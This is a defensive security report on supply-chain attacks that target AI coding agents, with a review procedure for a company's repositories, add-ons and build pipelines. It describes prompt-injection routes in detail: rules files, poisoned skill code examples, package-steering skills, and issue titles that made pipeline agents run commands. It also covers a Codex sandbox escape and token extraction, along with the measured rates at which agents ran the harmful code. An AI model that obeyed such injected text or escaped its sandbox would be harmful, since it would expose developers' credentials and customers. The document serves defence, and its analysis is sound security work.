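One of those repositories was mantine-datatable, a JavaScript project. An attacker added a commit titled as a dependency update, but it changed no dependencies. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts six files in the commit. One was a 4.3-megabyte program that stole cloud, npm and GitHub credentials, and the other five were small files that made a developer's tools start it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI can be set to run a command when a session begins, VS Code can run one when a developer opens a folder, and npm runs whatever a project defines as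 its test command.

For Cursor, the attacker used a rules file, which the harness adds to the model's input. Forkast describes the same method in a commit to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository, where the rule applied to every session. This was prompt injection, because it worked only if the model read the text and followed it. With the settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code, the program started before any model had read anything, so a model trained to resist injection would have made no difference.

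When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, most of these tools first show a prompt asking whether to trust it. SafeDep observes that developers click through this prompt without reading it. The prompt also usually appears only once, so a developer who has trusted a repository may get no warning when someone later adds a malicious setting.

SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories. On 5 June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after the durabletask commit, which came from a contributor's compromised account (Kurmi, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*). Four days later, someone published the worm's source code. Vaughan (2026) counts fifteen developer tools among the worm's targets, so a review that checks only the files used in the first attacks is already out of date.

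The worm also altered files outside the project. Tenable found that it searched the developer's home folder for AI tools' settings and added its own startup command to them. That command would run in every later session, whatever project the developer opened, even after the infected repository was deleted.

### 0DIN: a repository without the malicious command

Mozilla's 0DIN team, which researches AI security, demonstrated an attack that kept the harmful command outside the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to set up a project they had prepared. The agent installed the project's requirements and tried to run it, but the program stopped with an error message that the user had to initialise it first. The agent ran the suggested setup command, which started a script that fetched a value from a source the attacker controlled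 and executed it, giving the attacker remote access to the machine.

In the tests by Bagmar and Saraf, every agent refused to install a suspicious package that an error message recommended. The 0DIN message recommended only the project's own setup command, which the README also mentioned, so a learned distrust of odd package names would not give an agent a reason to refuse it.

The script that fetches a value and executes it is in the repository, and a reviewer who opens it can see that it runs text from outside. A rule that flags every such script would catch this version of the attack, though it would also flag some legitimate installers. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they argue that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack because the command arrives only when the script runs and the attacker can change it at any time. A reviewer can reject the script without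 knowing what the command does.

This demonstration targeted one harness and does not show how often the attack would work. It is mainly useful for deciding what a reviewer or an approval prompt has to cover. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the command, the contents of any script it starts, and anything that script fetches.

### What a dependency scanner reports in each case

A dependency scanner lists packages, so it misses an attack in a repository's own files, such as a README, a rules file or an editor setting. If the attack is inside a package, the scanner lists the package but does not flag it until someone publishes an advisory.

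| What carries the attack | On the scanner's list? | Reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| README, code comment or rules file in a repository | No | Unlisted |
| Package that a malicious rules file introduced | Yes, once it is in the lockfile | Unmatched until someone reports it |
| Malicious Nx versions | Yes | Unmatched at first, then late |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | Yes | Unmatched |
| Miasma's files in source repositories | No | Unlisted |
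| Miasma's npm packages | Yes | Unmatched at first, then late |
| 0DIN's setup script | No | Unlisted |

The first malicious version of Nx appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and npm removed all the malicious versions about four hours later, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) is dated 27 August. A separate malware record for one of the plugins, @nx/js, appeared in the GCVE database (2025) at 23:12 UTC that day, roughly 20 hours after the removal. By then, a company that found a match could only learn that it had already been a victim.

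Content inspection doesn't depend on an advisory. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that the scanner sold by their company, Socket, flagged the Nx malware.

A package like jqwik may never get an advisory. Version 1.10.0 is the genuine release, so its hash is correct, and Crosley notes that no malware signature existed for it. Registries and advisory databases have to decide whether a maintainer's deliberate message to agents counts as malware. The company can decide for itself and block the version.

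The company can add the unlisted rules files and agent settings to the inventory described earlier, so that someone reviews the edit when a file's hash changes.

### What text detectors find

A text detector reads a document and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on known attacks, while others prompt a general-purpose model to classify the document. Kao and colleagues tested detectors on READMEs, and Wang and colleagues tested five others on 100 harmless and 100 malicious rules files. The table includes some of the detectors Kao and colleagues tested and all five from Wang and colleagues.

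| Detector | Material | Attacks flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | READMEs | 90% | 0% |
| o3 | READMEs | 90% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | READMEs | 30% | 0% |
| LLM Guard, filter for code | READMEs | 90% | 90% |
| LLM Guard, filter for prompt injection | READMEs | 30% | 30% |
| PromptArmor, using GPT-5 | Rules files | 80% | 34% |
| PIShield | Rules files | 79% | 11% |
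| PromptGuard | Rules files | 54% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | Rules files | 51% | 16% |
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | Rules files | 0% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that no detector is reliable, but GPT-4o and o3 did well when the instruction was in the README itself. When it was on a linked page, GPT-4o flagged only 30% of attacks and o3 only 10%. A detector probably needs to receive the linked pages too. All the README figures are multiples of 10%, so the researchers may have tested only a few files. They also used a very simple prompt, and a better one might improve the results.

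The two LLM Guard filters can't reliably tell malicious READMEs from harmless ones. The filter that looks for code flags nearly every README, because READMEs normally contain commands. The filter for prompt injection flagged harmless and malicious READMEs equally often.

Attacks are harder to detect in rules files because legitimate rules are also instructions to an agent. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for PromptArmor's many false alarms. Several of the attacks they print are blatant, stating in capital letters that all code must move from one package to another. A developer who read such a file would probably ask why, but the best detector missed a fifth of these files.

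False alarms matter more than they appear to in the table, because malicious files are rare. Suppose the company checks 1,000 rules files and five are malicious. At the error rates above, PIShield would flag about four of the five along with 109 harmless files, and PromptGuard would flag about three along with 50 harmless files. Either could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but neither is accurate enough to approve a file without human review.

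### A review procedure for the support service

The company should review the following files the same way it reviews its own program code. The file names are examples, since each harness and editor uses its own.

| Files | When they take effect | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settings, such as .claude/settings.json and .gemini/settings.json | An agent session starts | Run a command |
| Editor tasks, such as .vscode/tasks.json | A developer opens the folder | Run a command |
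| Package manager files, such as package.json, composer.json and Gemfile | Someone installs dependencies or runs tests | Run a command |
| Rules files, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and those in .cursor/rules | The harness loads them | Steer the agent |
| READMEs, setup guides and the pages they link to | The agent reads them | Steer the agent |
| Setup scripts | A person or agent runs them | Run commands, including ones fetched from outside |

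In the company's own repositories, every change to these files needs approval from a person who didn't write it and who knows how the harness uses the file. GitHub can enforce this by assigning owners to particular files. Agents can propose changes but not approve them. The rule must also block every account, including automated ones, from changing the main branch directly. Otherwise, someone who stole a contributor's account could skip the review. Nx already required its owners to approve changes, but the attackers bypassed that review by using the stolen publishing token.

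For each change, reviewers should ask what command could run as a result, what it could install and from where, and what data could leave the machine, not only whether the text is clear. They should open every script the text mentions, follow the links in setup instructions, and read the raw file, since a formatted page can hide comments. If a commit is labeled as a dependency update but adds agent settings and leaves the lockfile unchanged, as in the Miasma case, reviewers should send it straight to the security team.

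Other people's repositories need a different approach because the company doesn't control who changes them. A developer can read the files in the table on GitHub's website before cloning anything. If the project still seems useful, the developer should first set it up in an isolated environment with no access keys and restricted outgoing traffic. They should refuse the editor's trust prompt until they finish the review, and repeat the review after downloading updates.

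Text inside packages is the hardest to review. The service has about 100 packages, and each new version can bring new text, so reading all of it isn't realistic. When developers add or upgrade a package by hand, they can read its release notes and have a detector check its README and description. Other text will go unreviewed, so the agent's permissions have to limit what hidden instructions can make it do. For instance, an agent that reads test output shouldn't be able to delete files outside its working copy without approval.

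Finally, the company should keep an approved copy of each developer's personal agent settings and regularly compare it with the version on the developer's laptop. Otherwise no reviewer would see a startup command that malware had added to the settings.

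## Vetting agent skills, tool servers and editor extensions

Files in a cloned repository reach an agent when a developer opens the project, but developers choose to install skills, tool servers and editor extensions (programs that add features to a code editor), often for every project on the laptop. The company can therefore vet these add-ons before developers install them, but it also has to control what happens afterwards, because in several recent attacks the add-on was harmless when people installed it.

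### What each add-on can do and how it changes

| Add-on | How it gets onto the machine | Rights | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Someone copies a folder into the project or their personal settings | Its text steers the agent, and its scripts run with the agent's rights | When someone installs it again |
| Plugin | The harness downloads a Git repository | The user's rights | On reinstallation, or automatically if the user allows it |
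| Local tool server | A configuration file names a command that starts it | The user's rights, plus any access keys it receives | At the next start, if nobody fixed the version |
| Remote tool server | A configuration file names its address | Whatever account the company connects | Whenever the operator likes |
| Editor extension | The editor downloads it from a marketplace | The user's rights | Often automatically |

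A plugin bundles several add-ons for one harness, such as skills, tool servers and commands that run at startup. Red Hat (2026) warns that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, and that a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. Unit 42, a security research team, says a malicious skill doesn't need a software flaw to reach files, command lines and password stores, because the agent can already use them.

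A dependency scanner can find known vulnerabilities in the program that installs the add-ons. For example, OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* covers OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. Versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugins from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, without checking that the files were intact. A scanner that covers developers' laptops can match this advisory to the openclaw npm package and recommend version 2026.4.8. This match doesn't show whether anyone tampered with a plugin that the old version installed.

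### Skills that are harmful from the start

The simplest attack is to upload a malicious skill and wait for users to install it. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, counted 28 such skills published between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers disguised them as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed password-stealing malware.

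Estimates of how common such skills are vary with the definition. Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads. Snyk (2026) reported critical security flaws in 13% of skills, but a flaw can be accidental. Bitdefender and Snyk both sell security products. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that anyone has checked a skill just because an open registry lists it.

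The ClawHub skills needed a person to run a command. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill could make an agent run harmful code without instructing it to. Skills often include code examples, which agents copy into their own work. The researchers hid harmful code in these examples and in configuration templates. One example extracted text from a PDF but also sent the machine's environment variables, which often include access keys, to an outside server.

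They started with 81 handwritten skills and used a model to expand the set to 1,070. They then gave each skill to eight harness-model pairs, along with an ordinary request to process a file.

| Harness and model | Agent wrote or ran harmful code | Agent ran it | Run failed for technical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
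| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The researchers' headline range, 11.6% to 33.5%, comes from the first column of results, so it includes harmful code that the agent wrote but never ran. The low end is also misleading because most Codex runs failed for technical reasons and counted as unsuccessful attacks. Among the Codex runs that finished, the agent wrote or ran harmful code in about 30%.

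The researchers also tested skills that openly told the agent to run the harmful code. They report this test only for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, where none of the 1,070 attempts worked. With the same pair, the hidden version ran in 2.3% of attempts. The fair comparison is between 0% and 2.3%, a much smaller difference than between 0% and 33.5%.

Sonnet ran code from 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Most of the increase probably came from code that Sonnet wrote in both harnesses but only OpenHands executed. Qu and colleagues conclude that the harness hardly matters for a well-trained model, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But the difference in execution matters to a company choosing a harness, since a reviewer can still delete harmful code that hasn't run.

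Only one skill succeeded with all three models in Claude Code. It added an attacker's registry to pip's settings, the kind of attack that most agents missed in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. Sonnet ran code from 25 skills in Claude Code, and 18 of those skills tampered with packages or configuration. Reviewers should therefore check a skill first for changes to package manager settings.

### Skills that steer the choice of packages

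A skill can also recommend a harmful package instead of containing harmful code itself. *Trust Me, Import This*, from May 2026, measured how often this works on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tried to make the models use a package called awesome_request in tasks that normally call for the well-known requests library.

A plain recommendation in the skill got the package into the model's code or install commands in 7% to 88% of tasks on one set of programming prompts, depending on the model. After an automated process reworded the skill, the range rose to 35% to 100%, and the largest model followed the recommendation most often. The reworded skills succeeded on 21% to 62% of popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. These figures don't measure how often anyone installed the package. The study didn't include commercial agents, but the similar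 attack through rules files described earlier also worked on those.

The attack never worked when the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or obscured it heavily. It still worked when they disguised the name lightly, for example by giving it in pieces for the agent to join. Reviewers therefore have a good chance of finding the attack if they list every package a skill mentions, including names given in pieces, and ask why the skill needs each one.

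A skill can also redirect the installation of a genuine package. Prompt Security demonstrated this with a plugin presented as a helper for keeping Python libraries secure. When a developer asked for the httpx library, the plugin's skill sent the installation to a source the attacker controlled.

### Copies that turn malicious later

The tool server postmark-mcp was an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, although Postmark had not published it. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the first 15 versions had worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email.

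A company that vetted an early version would have found nothing harmful in the code, though it could have noticed that the publisher wasn't Postmark. Restricting the server's permissions would have helped little, because the server needed to send email to do its job. A scanner that read the tool-server configuration could have listed the package, but it would have had no advisory to match it against until someone found the extra line. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version offered the best chance of catching that line.

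An attacker used the same approach on skills in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, from the genuine GitHub organisation, paperclipai, into one called getpaperclipai. On 5 July the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the originals.

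On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, but they included an instruction to open the guide if the agent needed to install Paperclip. Some of the skills also sent the agent to another skill that led to the guide. A reviewer who read only one skill's main file would therefore have seen no harmful command.

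Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity stresses that this total covers several skills and doesn't count unique users, so the number of victims is unknown. The skills were eighth on the registry's trending list on the day they turned malicious, so popularity is a poor reason to trust a skill.

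The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, and both got advisories that a dependency scanner can match. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious. Many people and automated tools watch new PyPI packages, and skill registries evidently lacked equally effective monitoring.

According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity found dozens of skills besides this attacker's that were malicious or behaved dangerously. It also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

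### Plugin4Shell: a pin that the harness didn't check

Pinning should prevent this kind of change. A plugin marketplace can record the identifier of the reviewed Git commit, and the harness then installs only that commit. In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, could install something other than the pinned commit.

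Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that someone who controls a plugin's repository can use the pinned commit's identifier as a branch name. The agent then fetches the branch's contents, while the pin still looks correct. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, says the agents never verified that the files they received matched the pinned commit. If automatic updates are on, the attack works without the user clicking anything.

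An attacker has to control the plugin's repository to exploit the flaw, so it is most dangerous when someone steals a trusted publisher's account or the publisher turns malicious. Pinning is meant to protect against these cases.

Claude Code fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 and Codex in version 0.146.0. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reported on 21 September that Copilot had no fix and that Gemini CLI, which Google had discontinued, would not get one. According to AIR Security, marketplaces can't repair the flaw because it is in the agents. A company can protect itself without waiting for a fix by keeping its own copy of the reviewed plugin and checking that the installed files' hashes match it.

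### The tampered Claude Code extension

In October 2026 an attacker tampered with an extension marketplace without compromising the extension's publisher. In *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, traces the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks, a supplier of model training and hosting. The key gave access to old records of coding-agent sessions, and a few of those records still contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential there.

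On 29 October, the attacker used that credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that Cursor's marketplace uses to serve extensions. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Owen (2026), in *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means*, points out that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some of those users may have received an altered copy without requesting it.

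OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious extension differed from the normal one in only one file, where someone had inserted 66 lines before Anthropic's code. Those lines tried to set up remote login access for the attacker. Cursor's *Security notice* says this step failed on most machines because the malware lacked administrator rights. The malware still sent the attacker details about the machine and installed scripts that could keep running after the user removed the extension.

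Early accounts of the incident were partly wrong. OpenSourceMalware first reported that the attacker had published the extension on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) compared the initial claims with registry records, and Cursor later confirmed that Open VSX never hosted the malware. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and its November update added 2.1.312. A company that searched its laptops on the first day should search them again for 2.1.312.

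The extension's name and listed publisher were correct, so a check of its source would have passed. An ordinary dependency scan wouldn't have listed it, because editor extensions aren't in a project's lockfile. The company could have caught it by comparing the downloaded file with the copy on Open VSX.

### What skill scanners detect

Skill scanners differ mainly in what they examine. Static scanners compare a skill's text and scripts with patterns from known attacks. Others use a language model to judge what the skill means. Mondoo, for instance, compares what a skill claims to do with what it actually does. Sandbox scanners run the skill on an isolated machine and record what it does, including the files it opens and the servers it contacts.

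The table combines two tests. Qu and colleagues ran the static scanner SkillScan on their 1,070 skills. *Trust Me, Import This* ran eight scanners on five package-steering skills, one for each model it attacked.

| Scanner | What it examines | Malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScan | Text and scripts | 971 of 1,070 (91%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, without a model | Text and scripts | 0 of 5 |
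| SkillRisk | Text and scripts | 0 of 5 |
| SkillCheck (Repello AI) | Text and scripts | 5 of 5, all rated low risk |
| Snyk Agent Red Teaming | An agent's responses to hostile inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with GPT-4.1 | Text and scripts, with a model's judgement | 0 of 5 |
| SkillCheck (Mondoo) | Text and scripts, with a trained classifier | 0 of 5 |
| SkillProbe | The skill's meaning, judged by several agents | 0 of 5 |
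| SandyClaw | Behaviour in a sandbox, with a model's judgement | 5 of 5 |

The difference between 91% and zero is probably due more to the skills than to the scanners. Many of Qu and colleagues' skills contained code that steals keys or opens remote access, which resembles known malware more than a sentence recommending a package does. SkillScan's result may also look better than it should, because several of the same researchers built it. It missed 99 skills, and 27 of those (2.5% of the total) also got past a model's safety training.

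Neither study measured false alarms, because the researchers ran the scanners only on malicious skills. A scanner that flagged every skill would have had a perfect score. Published reports suggest that false alarms could be a problem. Snyk rates a reference guide as medium risk, partly because it describes how to install plugins from public sources (skills.sh, *claude-plugins-reference-2026*, 2026). Mondoo labels a skill from Anthropic's repository as vulnerable to remote code execution. These warnings may be technically correct, but they don't help a reviewer tell a malicious skill from a useful one.

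Attackers can also test a skill on the scanners before they upload it. *Trust Me, Import This* revised one of its skills using the reasons the scanners gave for their verdicts. Snyk's tool then reported no issue, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still steered the model in 66% of tasks, down from 90%.

A company that wants automated help should combine a sandbox test with a review by a model from a different supplier than the agent's. Some indirect evidence supports using a different model. Three models tested in Claude Code each wrote or ran harmful code for 13% to 21% of Qu and colleagues' skills, but all three did so with only 1.6% of the skills. The models were doing tasks rather than reviewing skills, and nobody had tuned the skills to fool all three, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

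### Vetting the support service's add-ons

Suppose the support-service company's first skill, changelog, contains only instructions for writing release notes. The second, db-migrate, has a script that changes a database's structure. The tool server, helpdesk-search, is a Python package installed on the developers' laptops that lets the coding agent search old support tickets. All three names are invented.

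| Check | changelog | db-migrate | helpdesk-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The company writes its own version | The database maker's repository | The PyPI package named on the helpdesk supplier's website |
| Pinned content | A copy in the company's repository | A copy there, with a hash of every file | Exact version, package hashes and saved tool descriptions |
| Rights | Read the project's history | Change a test database | Search tickets, but not edit or export them |
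| Updates | Only when the developers edit it | When the company needs a new feature or a security fix | After a seven-day wait, or sooner for a security fix |
| Second review | Any edit | Any changed file | A new version, a changed description or a request for more rights |

**Source.** As with new packages, the developer starts from the maker's own website, because searching a registry for "Paperclip" in July 2026 could have led to the attacker's copy. Writing a short skill without scripts is often easier than vetting a stranger's.

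A reviewer reads every file in the skill's folder, including those the main instructions mention only in passing, and treats code examples as code that will run. Any package name, web address or change to settings needs an explanation. The company then stores the approved folder in its own repository and sets the harness to load skills only from there. The command that starts helpdesk-search should point to the installed, approved version, because a command that names only the package may fetch a newer version.

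**Access rights.** The db-migrate script gets a password for the test database but not the live one. The search server gets a read-only account. Its results still contain text that customers wrote, so even a server with no malicious code can deliver an injected instruction. The agent should therefore need a person's approval before it acts outside the project.

**Updates.** The company turns off automatic updates for add-ons, including editor extensions, and distributes approved versions itself. Waiting one day before updating would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which Cursor removed after 11 hours. But even two weeks wouldn't have been long enough to avoid the cloned Paperclip skills, so waiting can't replace the review. Waiting also delays security fixes, such as the agent updates that fixed Plugin4Shell. The company should install such fixes as soon as it has confirmed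 that the file is genuine.

**Second review.** When a hash changes, someone other than the person who wants the update compares the old and new files. This takes much less time than the first review because the reviewer reads only the differences. A single added line, like the one in postmark-mcp, is easy to see. If the new version of helpdesk-search requests permission to export tickets, the reviewer should repeat the rights check and ask how the tool's job has changed. If nobody can explain the request, the company keeps the old version.

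## Protecting build and release pipelines that run AI agents

A harmful skill or extension affects the developers who install it. An attacker who gets into a company's build pipeline can do more damage, because the pipeline's output goes to every customer. A build pipeline automatically tests, packages and releases a program. On GitHub, developers describe a pipeline in a file called a workflow. An event, such as a new commit, a new issue or a set time of day, starts the workflow on a temporary machine.

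The pipeline needs secrets to do this work. The support service's pipeline has a key to the cloud account where the service runs, a token for publishing ticket-tools to the private registry, and keys for the AI suppliers. GitHub also gives each run a token that lets the workflow act on the repository.

The labelling agent runs in the same build system, and nobody approves its commands as it reads new issues. If the agent can run commands, a stranger who writes an issue may be able to run them too. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that before such agents, an outsider usually had to contribute code or take over a maintainer's account to get into a pipeline.

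### Cline: an issue title that led to a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs as an editor extension or a command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that on 21 December 2025 the team added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

The issue workflow could read the repository but not change it, and the only secret it used directly was a key for Claude. The weak point was the cache, where GitHub Actions keeps downloaded dependencies so that later runs start faster. Workflows on a repository's main branch share one cache, and Cline's nightly release workflow took its dependencies from it. An attacker who could run commands in the issue workflow could replace the cached files and wait for the release workflow to run them with access to the publishing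 tokens. Those tokens were for nightly test versions, but Khan found that they could also publish ordinary releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but it wasn't fixed. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. By then someone else had probably exploited the flaw. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title told the agent to install a helper package (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). The wording resembled tests that Khan had left in a public repository. Khan had also noticed signs of tampering in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. The timing and method are good grounds for inferring a link between that issue and the stolen token.

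When Cline replaced its credentials, somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program's code was identical to the previous release, but the package had a new installation script that put the OpenClaw agent on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but fewer machines may have been affected because one machine can download a package repeatedly.

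Cline rates the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But OpenClaw can run commands on the user's machine, and an attacker could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer. The script ran because npm executed installation scripts automatically. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm's next major version would block dependencies' installation scripts unless a project allows them.

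A dependency scanner would not have listed the GitHub issue, and Cline version 2.3.0 had no advisory until after its release. The post-mortem describes giving a model shell access in an AI issue workflow as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since removed these workflows and stopped its release workflows from using the cache.

### The Codex issue-labelling research

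*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a similar route in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two researchers, from the security firm Depi, started from a workflow that suggested labels for new issues, much like the support service's. The route to the Codex npm package crossed five trust boundaries, which are points where text or commands pass into a part of a system that has more rights.

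| Boundary | Protection | What the research showed |
|---|---|---|
| From the issue to the model | None: any user could start the workflow, and the issue's text went into the prompt | An issue made the agent run commands |
| From the agent to the build machine | A sandbox that restricts files, processes and network access | An escape, but under a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's |
| From the build machine to GitHub | No GitHub tokens in the agent's own environment | The researchers read two tokens from the memory of the program that manages the job |
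| From the labelling workflow to a build workflow | Separate permissions | A possible route through the shared cache |
| From the build system to npm | Trusted publishing, explained below | A possible route, but no malicious release |

Worty and Madder write that they gained control of the real package's publishing pipeline. Antipov's narrower account in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (2026) is safer to rely on. The researchers ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment. They had tested the escape with a setting that lets the agent write files, whereas OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only sandbox. GitHub had also restricted cache writes by untrusted events in June 2026, so the fourth step depended on the workflow's permissions. Nobody has shown that the whole route worked against OpenAI's configuration.

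OpenAI fixed the workflow by replacing the agent with a plain request to a model that can't run commands. There is no evidence that anyone infected the official package, and Codex users don't need to do anything. The flaw has no CVE number, and a dependency scanner would have no package version to flag anyway, because the problem was in OpenAI's build system.

The fix also works for the support service, because choosing a label doesn't require running commands. The model can return one label from a fixed list, and a short script can check that the label is on the list before applying it. A malicious issue can still cause the model to choose the wrong label, but that doesn't give the attacker access to anything.

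### How LiteLLM lost its publishing access

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 began with Trivy, the vulnerability scanner that had the highest recall in Mandl and colleagues' test. Trivy is itself a program that pipelines download and run. Trent (2026) recounts in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* that attackers stole a token from Trivy's project in February through a badly configured workflow. The project didn't replace all its credentials, and on 19 March the attackers pointed most version labels of two Trivy components at malicious code, which then ran in pipelines that referred to those components by label.

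LiteLLM's pipeline also ran a compromised copy of Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three causes. They hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps. And the publishing credentials were long-lived tokens stored in that environment. They gave this account within days of the attack, while the investigation was still under way, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen token to Trivy.

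The attackers no longer needed the pipeline after that, so they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from files and environment variables. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), from the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, notes that LiteLLM's owner account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. Someone who checked the project's page that afternoon could have been falsely reassured.

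Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, almost three hours. The download figures support the longer times. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every user took the newest version.

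At the same rate, users would install LiteLLM about 260,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes, though, as with Cline, this isn't a count of victims. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs had no pinned version and took the latest.

| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| Anyone who installed LiteLLM during the attack without fixing the version, and received 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | Anyone who stayed on 1.82.6 or earlier |
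| Anyone who built a container image that way | Users of LiteLLM's official container image, which had fixed versions |
| Users of agent frameworks or tool servers that brought in LiteLLM as an unpinned transitive package | Users of LiteLLM's cloud service, or of the source code on GitHub |

### Why a daily scan was too late

Suppose the support service had built at 11:00 UTC that day without a lockfile, and its dependency scanner ran once a day. If the scan's timing is independent of the attack's, the chance that the scan runs during a three-hour window is 3 in 24, or one in eight. The table shows the same calculation for other hijacked packages, including Telnyx, a telephone-service library that the same attackers hijacked three days after LiteLLM.

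| Package | Time until removal or a clean release | Chance that a daily scan runs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, by PyPI's figure | 2 h 32 min | 11% |
| LiteLLM, by NHS Digital's figure | 2 h 59 min | 12% |
| Telnyx | 3 h 42 min | 15% |
| Nx | about 4 h | 17% |
| Cline 2.3.0 | about 8 h | 33% |

A scan at the right time would probably have found nothing, because scanners match packages against published advisories. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) is dated 25 March, the day after the attack. Hourly scanning would have meant about three scans during the window, still with no advisory to match. According to PyPI, the malware ran on installation, so the keys could have been stolen a few minutes after 11:00.

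Later scans can miss the attack. If the next morning's build also took the newest version, it would have installed a clean one, and a scan of it would have found no problem. The company would learn of the theft only from a record of what the earlier build installed. LiteLLM's notice includes scripts that search old build logs for the two versions.

### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, stops the package manager from installing any release younger than a set age. With a seven-day wait, the two LiteLLM versions wouldn't have been eligible until 31 March, and PyPI deleted them the day they were released. This protection doesn't depend on an advisory or on when a scan runs. One day would have been enough for every package in the table, and PyPI's example setting is three days. A week leaves more time to find malware but delays updates longer.

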